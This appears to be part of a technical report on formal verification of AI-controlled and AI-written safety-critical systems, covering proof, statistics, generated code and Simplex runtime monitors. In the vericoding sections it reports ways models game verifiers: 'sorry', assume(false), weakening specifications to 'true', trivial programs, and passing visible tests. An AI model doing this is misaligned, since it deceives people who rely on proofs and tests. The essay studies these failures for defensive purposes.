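Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs in service, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. A proof can provide information about *e*(*x*) but not *P*(*x*).

Suppose the camera over our points makes one error per 100,000 trains in ordinary light and one per 100 in low sun. If low sun affects one train in 1,000, the overall rate is about two errors per 100,000 trains. If the railway then cuts down some trees and low sun affects one train in 20, the rate rises to about 51 per 100,000, although the network is the same and every proof about it still holds. Such a change in the inputs is called a *distribution shift*.

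Engineers can measure how often inputs fall outside *X*. If 46,000 independent inputs from service all fall inside it, then at 99% confidence at most one input in 10,000 falls outside, as long as conditions stay the same. When *X* is a range of speeds and distances, this is easier than measuring errors, because a computer can check whether an input is in the range without knowing the right answer. But if a camera network has proofs only about tiny regions around known pictures, nearly every new picture is likely to fall outside *X*.

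Bensalem and colleagues point out that some misclassifications don't affect what the system does. For example, a car should brake for a cyclist whether its camera network reports a cyclist or a pedestrian. Dolcetti and colleagues write that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe, which seems too strict for perception.

### Proving the network and the car together

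One reply to the closed-loop problem is to include the physical system in the proof. Automated tools can do this by following all possible positions forward in time, but their guarantees usually cover only a limited period. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, avoid this limit by dividing the proof into two parts:

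```
1. The network has property ψ.
2. Any controller with property ψ keeps the whole system safe.
```

A network verifier proves the first part, and a person proves the second in an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks each step of the person's proof. Vehicle, a language by Daggitt and colleagues, translates the same definition of ψ for both tools so that the two parts can be combined.

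Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. In each step, the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor's measurement of the car's distance from the middle of the road is wrong by at most 0.25. The network reads the current and previous measurements and outputs a change in the car's sideways speed. Property ψ is that whenever both measurements are between −3.25 and 3.25,

```
| output + 2 × current − previous | < 1.25
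```

When we put this into the equations of motion, the car's speed and the accumulated wind cancel out. Only four quantities affect the next position:

| Quantity | Largest size |
|---|---|
| New change in the wind | 1 |
| Deviation that ψ allows the network | less than 1.25 |
| Twice the current sensor error | 0.5 |
| Previous sensor error | 0.25 |

These add up to less than 3, so the car stays less than 3 units from the middle. The next measurement is then less than 3.25 units from the middle, so ψ applies again. If the car starts in the middle with no wind and no sideways speed, the argument holds for any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues used four theorem provers to prove that the car never leaves the road.

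The formula "previous − 2 × current" satisfies property ψ exactly and would keep the car on the road by itself. A network is therefore worth using only if it does something else better, such as steering more smoothly, while staying within the deviation that ψ allows.

### Vancomycert

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little can fail to cure the infection. The network sets a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the patient's blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons.

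The property of the whole system is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the network gives. In the model, the concentration from a dose rises to a peak as the body absorbs the drug and then falls. The height of the peak is *K* times the dose, where *K* depends on the patient's blood volume and on how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The network therefore has to satisfy

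```
current concentration + K × dose ≤ safe limit
```

If the limit is 40 units, the current concentration is 25, and each gram adds 20 at its peak, the network may give at most 0.75 grams.

The network verifier Marabou checks this for all allowed values of the five inputs. Sirman and colleagues used the theorem prover Rocq to show that the rule is enough to keep the concentration within the limit. Each dose has passed its peak before the next one, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the gap between the current concentration and the limit. The concentration is therefore still within the limit at the next dose, and the same argument applies to that dose.

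Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and modeled the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. They also acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. They did not evaluate how well the network chooses doses, because they only wanted to show that a trained network could satisfy the rule. The rule covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy it even though the infection went untreated.

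The theorem allows patients to start with some vancomycin in their blood, but its running total counts only the doses that the network gives. The same argument could probably cover the earlier drug, since its concentration also falls. The proof also treats *K* as fixed for each patient. If the patient's kidneys get worse during treatment, the body eliminates the drug more slowly and *K* rises, so a dose that satisfies the rule for the old *K* could be too high.

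Joint proofs of this kind are realistic for controllers with a few measured inputs, well-understood physics and a safety rule that engineers can write down. A drug pump may qualify if its model of the patient is good enough. Daggitt and colleagues mention network controllers for the cooling towers at CERN, which are probably an easier case. The camera over the points has thousands of inputs, and nobody has a formula for how trains and weather produce its pictures.

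### Adding statistics to a proof

An engineer could still formally verify the controller that uses a camera's output and measure the camera's accuracy separately. Suppose a camera network supplies the car's position in the crosswind example, and one reading in a million is wrong by more than 0.25. At ten readings a second, the proof's assumption about the sensor would fail about once every 28 hours of driving. The car might still stay on the road after such a failure, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

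Bensalem and colleagues want to carry such error rates through to a guarantee about the whole system. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the surroundings are uncertain. Instead, they aim to show, with a stated confidence, that the probability of error is below a stated limit. For perception, they propose to compare each new input with recorded examples:

1. Record the network's internal values for known pictures, group similar ones, and enclose each group in a box.
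2. Mark each box as good or bad, depending on whether the network was right about its pictures.
3. Use the known pictures in a box to limit the error rate for new pictures that fall inside it.
4. Estimate how often new pictures will fall inside any of the marked boxes.

Suppose 4,605 new test pictures fall inside one good box, and the network gets them all right. Its error rate inside that box is then at most one in 1,000, with 99% confidence. But with 1,000 such boxes, about ten of these limits could be wrong, so a claim about all the boxes together would need more pictures or a weaker limit. Bensalem and colleagues do not combine the error rates inside the boxes with the chance that a picture falls outside them, and leave that to future work.

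This method could support a claim of one error in 1,000 or 10,000 pictures, if the test pictures represent the conditions in service. A claim of one in a billion would again need billions of pictures, and engineers would have to collect new ones after a distribution shift.

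## What proof can establish about AI-generated code

Engineers can verify a points program written by a language model the same way they would verify one written by a person, and models can now write the proof too. Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that this would make verification cheap. It now is for many small programs, and the main risk has become that the specification is wrong or incomplete.

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into three steps:

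1. Turn the user's request into a formal specification.
2. Write code that is meant to meet the specification.
3. Prove that it does.

A model may do all three, or a person may write the specification and leave the rest to the model.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a Lean proof, so a model's wrong guess produces only an error message. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of using a model to write Lean proofs, argues that once a statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what the proof contains.

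A faulty kernel could still accept an invalid proof. Lean (2026), a presentation about the Lean language, lists separate kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, so a buyer can check the same proof with several of them.

The buyer also has to make sure that the model proved the right statement and added no assumptions. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe some of the tricks they guarded against:

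- In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof.
- In some other languages, `assume(false)` makes the verifier assume something impossible, from which it can prove anything.
- A model could change the required result to `true`, which every program satisfies.

They rejected answers that used the first two tricks, and they stopped models from editing the specification. They also expected that a model might open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, so that the verifier would ignore everything in between, but no model did this.

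With such checks in place, a proof from an untrusted model establishes the stated property as reliably as one from an expert. The checks do not detect a specification that was wrong from the start.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers. The model writes a specification and a program:

```
specification:  output[i] ≤ output[i+1] for every position i except the last
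program:        return the empty list
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that no two numbers in the output be in the wrong order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof, even though the program discards the user's data.

Adding conditions helps, but it takes several attempts to exclude every wrong program. The table shows what a program could return for the input [3, 1, 3].

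| The output must be in order and... | A program could return |
|---|---|
| (no other condition) | [ ] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| have the same length and use only values from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| have the same length and use exactly the values in the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| contain each value as many times as the input does | [1, 3, 3] only |

This omission is easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers say what they want, recommends running generated code on thousands of random inputs and checking a general property each time. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass every run and could also be proved to satisfy that property. The essay's simpler test, which expects [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 3, 2], would catch the error.

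The toy invariant for the points has the same weakness, since a program that never moves them satisfies it. Such a program is an easy answer for a model that is told only to produce something provable, because the proof is so short. Bursuc and colleagues looked through successful answers and found trivial solutions where the specification was weak.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use the term *vericoding* for generating code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. In one task, the program receives two binary numbers as lists of bits and must return their sum in the same form.

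Nine models from 2025 attempted the tasks that passed the quality checks. Each model had five tries on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

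Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to find much of the proof, while a Lean proof needs more guidance from its author. Verus checks Rust programs, so its proofs must also cover details such as numbers that grow too large to store. The three sets of tasks overlap but aren't identical, so the languages account for only part of the difference.

Bursuc and colleagues read five random solutions from each source in each language. About 9% of the specifications in this sample were too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated from another language. Roughly a quarter of the proofs were therefore valid for their own specifications but established something other than what the original task required.

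Models have improved quickly since then. DafnyBench is a set of 782 existing programs for which the model has to supply only what the verifier needs for the proof. The best model verified 68% of the programs in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89% in 2025. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a set based on competition problems remained challenging. On Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that changing the verification method raised the score from 15% to 55% on a small computing budget.

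By October 2026, some tests had become too easy to separate the best systems. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that several combinations of model and tools reached the ceiling on 100 Lean tasks about software. Claude Opus 5 came close even without extra tools. The evaluation covered only 100 of the full set of 500 tasks, and the rest may be harder.

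Most of these programs are short, and Bursuc and colleagues say theirs typically need fewer than 100 lines. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on whole software projects and counts a project only if the agent proves every specification in it. Partial credit could come mostly from easy specifications, and an unproved specification may mean the code is wrong. Similarly, if only 54 of a railway interlock's 55 safety rules are proved, a train may still be able to derail.

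ImperialViolet describes the time and money needed for a small proof. A programmer wrote a decompressor in Lean, including a function that builds a lookup table, and asked several models to prove four properties of the table. One was that decoding never leads to an entry outside the table. Without such a property, a fast decoder could read the wrong part of memory. The models finished in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They first had to rewrite some of the code because its style made proof difficult. The finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one, which would matter in a controller with a fixed cycle time.

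### Specifications written by the model

Code can be checked against a specification, but *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can judge whether the specification itself is right. Researchers work around this by using tasks whose correct answers they already know.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asks models to turn programming problems into formal specifications, then runs each specification on test cases. Some of the tests come from "hacks" on the contest site Codeforces, where contestants look for inputs that break each other's programs. Adding these tests lowered the share of specifications that passed:

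| Model | Without the tests from hacks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

A model's review of its own work was a poor substitute for these tests. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, it marked 49 as correct.

Models write worse specifications when they can see faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement in ordinary language together with a program that might not meet it. When the program was wrong, some of the specifications were weak, and others repeated the program's mistake. A proof can then succeed because the specification and the program share the same mistake. Informal reasoning about the program, which a model did in ordinary language, better predicted whether the code met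 the requirement.

One precaution is to write the specification before the code, or to have someone who can't see the code write it. This won't help if both authors misread the request in the same way. Alstom's practice of having an independent validator choose the forbidden situations would be better protection.

Models also do better when asked for single assertions rather than complete specifications, according to a review of earlier systems by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*. One system for hardware produced correct assertions 89% of the time, while complete specifications for Java programs often failed verification. These results come from older models. Even a list of correct assertions can have gaps, as the sorting example shows, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) says that experts must still review specifications manually to tell substantive ones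 from trivial ones.

### Asking the user to check

When only the user knows what she wants, the proved properties have to be in a form she can read. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts them in such a form for C programs. A model writes a program from a description, adds assertions about it, and passes them to bounded model checkers. The system translates the assertions that hold into English and inserts them in the program as comments.

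The researchers tested GPT-5.1 on 17 tasks, including a sudoku program and a filter for log files. It wrote 514 assertions, and the checkers verified 474 of them without further assumptions. Of the 35 that stayed unverified, 14 were in one program and resulted from false positives from the checkers, not errors in the code.

These guarantees are weaker than the comments may suggest. To keep the checking fast, the model first rewrites the program so that no loop runs more than five times. For a program that sorts up to 100 numbers, the proof therefore covers only a version that can handle a few. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property that holds in the reduced program can fail in the one the user receives.

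Their own sorting example also shows how little an assertion can mean. The model proposed two properties: that the program counts its swaps correctly, and that the finished list is in order. Neither requires the output to contain the original numbers. The assertion for the first property comes directly after the line that copies the count:

```
*total_swaps = local_total_swaps;
assert(*total_swaps == local_total_swaps);
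```

The formal statement compares a number with its own copy, so it would hold even if the program counted wrongly. A user who reads only the English sentence about correct counting would have no reason to suspect this.

Wu and colleagues asked crowdworkers ten multiple-choice questions about generated programs, showed verified comments to only some of the workers, and collected 400 completed questionnaires. The comments improved accuracy on eight of the ten questions, and on one it rose from 40% to 100%. But each question was about something a verified assertion stated, so the comments nearly gave the answer. The study shows that people can use verified comments to learn what a program does. It didn't test whether they notice a missing property, which matters more for safety.

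### Comparing a specification with a running system

Researchers can check a specification of an existing system by comparing it with recordings of what the system does. *SysMoBench* (2025) does this for specifications that AI models write for real systems. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) reports that leading models scored close to 100% on this benchmark for valid syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the recordings. One model, asked to describe a particular program that keeps several computers in agreement, produced the textbook version of the method, which had little to do with that program.

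Dubray studied an operating system lock that only one thread (a separate strand of a program's work) may hold at a time. He recorded 28 steps, noting for each the lock's state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards. To grade a specification, he started it in the recorded "before" state, applied the action, and compared the result with the recorded "after" state. The lock changed in 22 of the steps.

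Four Claude models each wrote one specification. All four passed the syntax check, a bounded search for errors, and a check of three invariants that experts had written.

| Model | Steps matched, out of 28 | Changes matched, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 19 |
| Fable 5 | 14 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

Haiku 4.5's specification ignored every action, so no thread could ever take the lock. It therefore satisfied the rule that two threads never hold the lock at the same time, just as motionless points satisfy the toy invariant.

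In the replay, Fable 5's specification never released the lock, although it did when run from the beginning. The release depended on an extra variable that the recordings didn't contain, and the replay left that variable with the wrong value. The low score therefore came partly from the format Dubray had asked for. When he asked for a simpler format, in which one function calculates the next state, all four models matched every step.

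The simpler format was not enough for a larger system. Dubray tried it with 97 recorded steps from Etcd Raft, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. None of the 20 specifications passed every check, although one that he wrote by hand matched all the recordings. He attributes the failures to the difficulty of understanding the protocol.

Recordings can show that a specification describes the system, but not that the system is correct. If the lock had a bug, a faithful specification would include the bug. Grading specifications against recordings is therefore more useful for modelling the surroundings of a new program, such as the detectors and motors around an interlock, than for deciding what the program should do.

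### Bugs in software with proofs

The compression library lean-zip is a good test of what proof adds to AI-written code, because it is much larger than a benchmark task. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison built it with about 660 sessions of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, between February and April 2026. Its main theorem covers all data below a size limit:

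```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

This is a strong statement, because no test suite could cover all such data. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem by itself doesn't establish that the compressed file is smaller, or that other programs can open it. According to Lean's presentation, the AI-written version also passed a test suite, and tests of this kind can check compatibility with existing files.

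The author of kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* then had a Claude agent attack the library. He removed the theorems and the documentation first, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. After about 105.8 million runs in 19 hours, it had found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered and two bugs outside it:

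- The part that opens ZIP archives trusted the file size stated in the archive. A 156-byte file claiming to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run, could reserve too little memory. For *n* bytes of data it reserves 24 + *n*. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number it can store, the sum wraps round to 23. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space.

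The second bug was in the trusted base of every Lean program, so no proof about lean-zip could have exposed it. A proof could have exposed the first if someone had written the property. Fuzzing found no bugs in the remaining code, which is good evidence that proof works, although fuzzing mainly finds crashes and memory errors and might miss a wrong answer that causes neither.

Cryptographic libraries are a less favourable case. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries whose developers had formally verified parts of the code. Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the order of bytes in some versions and caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication that other proofs relied on.

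Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* gives the view of a developer who worked on one of the libraries. In a decade of such projects, bugs had repeatedly appeared in the unverified parts, while large verified parts stayed free of them. Nine of Kobeissi's 13 findings fit that account, as do most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in 2017. Kobeissi's other four findings show that "verified" code can still be wrong if its specification is wrong.

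Translation between languages is another weak point. Hax, a tool for verifying such libraries, converts Rust code into F*, a language for proofs, in 35 stages. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi identifies ways in which the conversion can change the meaning of the code, so that the proof is about a slightly different program. An AI that keeps revising a program until the verifier accepts it may, even without malicious intent, end up with one that passes only because of such a difference.

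### Generated control logic

Most of this evidence concerns sorting, arithmetic and data formats. For industrial controllers, Chen and colleagues used tests, not proofs, to find that about 72% of generated programs matched the correct outputs. Researchers are now combining generation with stronger checks. *SemaPLC* (2026) requires a code-writing agent's output to pass a verification step, and *PLCWorld* (2026) runs generated controller programs in simulated plants. *Spec2Control* (2025) starts from requirements in ordinary language, which again raises the question of who decides whether the requirements have been understood.

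In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the software he built for his own restaurant. Claude models wrote the payment code, which is in daily use. This control logic has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement even when messages get lost. Like an interlock, it must block some actions, such as cancelling an order after the customer's payment has gone through.

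The core of the payment code has 2,725 lines and nine control states. Claude agents wrote a model of it and its surroundings in about 530 lines. They took the required properties from the comments and mechanisms in the code. One invariant says that the system must never reach a state in which all of these are true:

- The processor has charged the customer.
- The till shows the order as declined or cancelled.
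- The till has no record of the payment.
- The till has left no note that would let a later search find the charge.

The model checker covered every reachable state in under a second because each version of the model had only about 40 to 100 states. The invariants held for the failures the code was designed to handle. Dubray then added other failures one at a time, and the audit found seven gaps.

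In one of the added failures, a customer taps her card just as the staff cancel the order. The processor takes the money, but neither its reply to the cancellation nor a follow-up query shows the charge. If the till then marks the order as cancelled and leaves no note, the customer has paid for a cancelled order and the system cannot detect it. The repaired code leaves a note whenever a charge might still be in effect. Checking that code exposed another small defect, which a second patch corrected.

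Dubray found the worst problem when he tested the code with the processor's own test service. The replies had a different structure from the one the code expected, so a series of recovery steps could never run. His earlier tests had used an *emulator*, a program that imitates the card terminal and the processor. The emulator used the same incorrect structure as the code, so tests with it could not have revealed the problem. A test suite is also a kind of specification, and it can contain the same mistakes as the code.

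Claude models wrote the code, the model, the audit and the repair, so all four may share other mistakes that nobody has found, which Dubray lists as a limitation. This is a reason to test code against something its author didn't make. Bursuc and colleagues similarly hid their ordinary tests from the models, because a model that can see the tests can easily write a program that passes them without solving the task.

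Railways are better placed than most users of generated code to verify it, because their rules exist before the program. If a model's program omits one of the track sections over a set of points, an invariant written by the same model may omit it too. A prover using SafeCap's rules would return a counterexample with a train on that section, and the model could use the counterexample to correct its program.

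## Using a verified safety monitor around an unverified component

The best-known way to put a monitor around an unproved component is the *Simplex architecture*. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- The *complex controller* does the job well but comes with no guarantee. Here it is a neural network.
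- The *fallback controller* is simple enough to verify, and only has to keep the system safe.
- The *monitor* decides which of the two is in control.

In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor computes which states the system could reach under that command before the next check. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

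Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes. The learner may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. The fallback doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. For example, Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its fallback, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

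### When the monitor must switch

A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but no fallback can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the system in *recoverable* states, meaning states from which the fallback would keep it safe if it took over. The monitor lets the complex controller act only if every state the controller could reach before the next check is recoverable.

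The proof is an induction like the one for the points. The system starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts a command only after checking that the next state will be recoverable. If it rejects the command, the fallback takes over while the state is still recoverable and keeps the system safe. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, so it would hold even if the controller chose commands at random.

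A monitor that always switched to the fallback would also satisfy the rule, but it would make the complex controller useless. Engineers want the recoverable set to be as large as possible, though they can usually prove recovery for only part of it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the set by switching between several fallback controllers. Their system stayed safe on a physical robot when they injected faults.

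The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the unverified component. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever once it takes over. Newer designs return control once the system is well inside the recoverable set, because returning it at the edge could cause the two controllers to keep taking over from each other.

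### The braking example

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake. The brakes take effect after a reaction time *t* and then slow the vehicle at a constant rate *a*. It covers *v*·*t* during the reaction time and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so the monitor must switch once

```
gap ≤ v·t + v²/(2a)
```

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 5 metres per second squared, this distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

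The rule is easy to prove. Once the vehicle is braking at exactly *a*, the gap and the braking distance *v*²/(2*a*) both shrink at *v* metres per second. A gap that was long enough when braking began therefore stays long enough until the vehicle stops. If the real deceleration is lower than *a*, the gap shrinks faster than the braking distance, and the vehicle can run out of room.

Here is what happens if the monitor switches at a measured 50 metres but one assumption is wrong:

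| What is different from the model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops just short of the obstacle |
| Wet road, so *a* is 4 instead of 5 | Hits it at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| Sensor reads the gap as 5 metres too long | Hits it at 7.1 m/s (25 km/h) |
| Complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the reaction time | Hits it at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) |

In the last three cases, the proof is correct and the monitor behaves as the engineer proved it would. A monitor that checks only ten times a second would add a smaller error, because the vehicle can travel two metres between checks. The engineer has to include that tenth of a second in *t*.

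She can protect the vehicle by using worst-case values. With *a* = 3 and a 5-metre allowance for the sensor, the monitor switches to the fallback at about 82 metres. This is 32 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road, and in traffic with 60-metre gaps the fallback would be braking most of the time.

A monitor can also test the model while the vehicle is running. For example, it can compare the measured deceleration with the assumed *a* each time the vehicle brakes, and increase the switching distance if the brakes are weaker than expected. Engineers can derive such checks from the proof, so that the theorem applies to a run as long as every measured step fits the model. But these checks can't warn of the first icy patch, because they find the error only after the vehicle has started to slide.

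### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two systems controlled by neural networks. In one, a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a rod balanced upright. They calculated a region of angles and speeds from which a conventional controller should be able to recover, and an index that rises from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the region's edge. The monitor switches to the conventional controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls below 0.1. In one test, a push drove the system towards instability, and the conventional controller stabilized it.

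Their monitor doesn't quite follow the rule above, because it checks the current state, not the states that the next command could lead to. A bad command could in principle take the rod from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it never happened in extensive experiments. They didn't have the monitor predict the next states partly because the computer had little time to spare. A full cycle through the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

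Their other system is a rover that drives along corridors. Its network steers using distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures range with laser light, and a camera looks for a code at the end of the route. The monitor and fallback use only the LiDAR, because its distances are more precise than a camera's and need no learned component to interpret them. As the rover nears a wall or obstacle, it enters zones where the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. Nesti and colleagues set these zones by experiment because the wheels slipped a lot on the corridor floor.

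| Test | What the monitor did |
|---|---|
| Ordinary run, network limited to 1 m/s | Nothing, and the rover finished |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | Ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | Limited the speed in both curves and briefly on the straight, and the rover finished |

These are single runs, so they don't show how often the fallback generally engages. They do suggest that the monitor has little downside when the network behaves well.

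The rover's side zones are narrow because the corridor is only about two metres wide, and wider zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues justify the narrow zones partly by noting that the network can't command a speed above 1 metre per second. The monitor therefore depends on the component it is supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed this speed limit. The rover didn't crash, but the safety argument for the side zones no longer applied.

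The speed limits are a simple example of a *shield*, which blocks or changes single commands and otherwise leaves the learned controller in control. A railway interlock works the same way when it blocks a command to move the points under a train. Shields usually interfere less than a full handover, but they depend on the same model and sensors. Jäger and colleagues note that filters which recalculate the best safe command in every cycle can also cause *chattering*, rapid jumps back and forth in the command.

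### How often the fallback took over

Musau and colleagues measured this on a simulated racing car, one-tenth of normal size. Their monitor calculates every position the car could reach in the next second and switches if any of these overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted path of another car. The fallback steers towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre. They tried three complex controllers at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second, with and without obstacles. Adding up their results gives 60 one-minute runs for each entry:

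| Complex controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor | Share of commands rejected, by setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 | 0–79% |
| Neural network with a camera | 41 | 12 | 2–81% |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 | 25–87% |

The monitor helped the network a great deal, but it rejected most of the network's commands when the car was moving fast. It rejected 2% to 20% of commands at 0.5 metres per second and 62% to 81% at 1.5 metres per second. In the worst of these settings, the average commanded speed after the monitor intervened can only have been about 0.5 metres per second, a third of the speed the network commanded.

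Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the controller that steers towards the widest gap, but in their figures they rose from 6 to 10. All ten happened at 0.5 metres per second in the races with fewer cars, where this controller had no collisions without a monitor. The researchers hadn't verified their fallback, and chose it because it was simple and good at avoiding obstacles. A car that slows down or stops on a racetrack may get in the way of the others. Whatever the cause, adding an unverified fallback to a fairly safe controller can make it less safe.

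In later experiments, looking more than one second ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback took over much more often. No time horizon can rule out every accident, because another car may swerve so suddenly that no response would prevent a crash.

Verifying a fallback is difficult if it has to do more than brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation. In this kind of design, the system always keeps a complete plan that it has already checked and that ends safely. It accepts a new command only if it can find another safe plan from wherever the command leads. Otherwise, it follows the stored plan. The fallback can then be another neural network, because a bad suggestion from it fails the check. Mehmood and colleagues used neural controllers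 in this way to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. The guarantee still depends on the model that the system uses to check the plans.

### What the monitor depends on

The fallback needs a safe state to put the system in. Trains and most factory machines can stop, and a stopped train is usually safe if the signals behind it are red. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may not be safe. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback must plan ahead. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a surveillance drone with a separate battery monitor that has to order a landing while there is still enough charge to land. A drug pump may have no safe state, because stopping the drug leaves the patient untreated.

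The monitor must also detect danger without relying on the component it guards. Desai and colleagues' framework guarantees that a drone avoids obstacles, assuming that its position estimates are accurate within known limits, that all obstacles are stationary and known in advance, and that there is no wind. Several of these assumptions would fail in a city with cranes and gusts of wind.

The monitor can check the camera over the points only if the track also has another reliable detector, in which case the railway may not need the camera. A monitor is more useful when the network does something the detector can't, such as choosing the order of trains or driving smoothly, and the detector only has to show that the track is clear.

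It is easier to check whether the network is running at all, although this check doesn't catch wrong answers. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend one for systems that use YOLO, a widely used object-recognition program, after finding flaws in its code that could make it crash. The system should detect that YOLO has stopped and move to a safe state if it can.

Some engineers would have the system itself detect conditions it wasn't designed for, such as fog for a car that may drive only in clear weather. The National Academies warn that if a learned component detects the fog, its errors become the monitor's errors. They also suggest a response less drastic than a full stop. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down to get a better look. By the braking formula, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second cuts its stopping distance from 50 metres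 to 15.

Finally, a monitor can enforce the wrong invariant, as the Warsaw interlock did.

### What a monitor does for the test budget

A monitor can make an extremely low accident rate much easier to support with tests. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command at some rate, and the monitor, its sensors or the fallback fail to deal with a certain fraction of those commands:

```
accidents per hour = dangerous commands per hour × fraction not stopped
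```

If a network issues one dangerous command per 10,000 hours, its monitor can miss at most one in 100,000 of those commands if the system is to have no more than 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. Under the formula for failure-free tests, supporting the network's rate at 99% confidence would take 46,000 hours of testing without a dangerous command. Supporting the monitor's rate at the same confidence would take 460,000 simulated or staged dangerous commands without a miss. Testing the system as a whole would take 4.6 billion hours without an accident.

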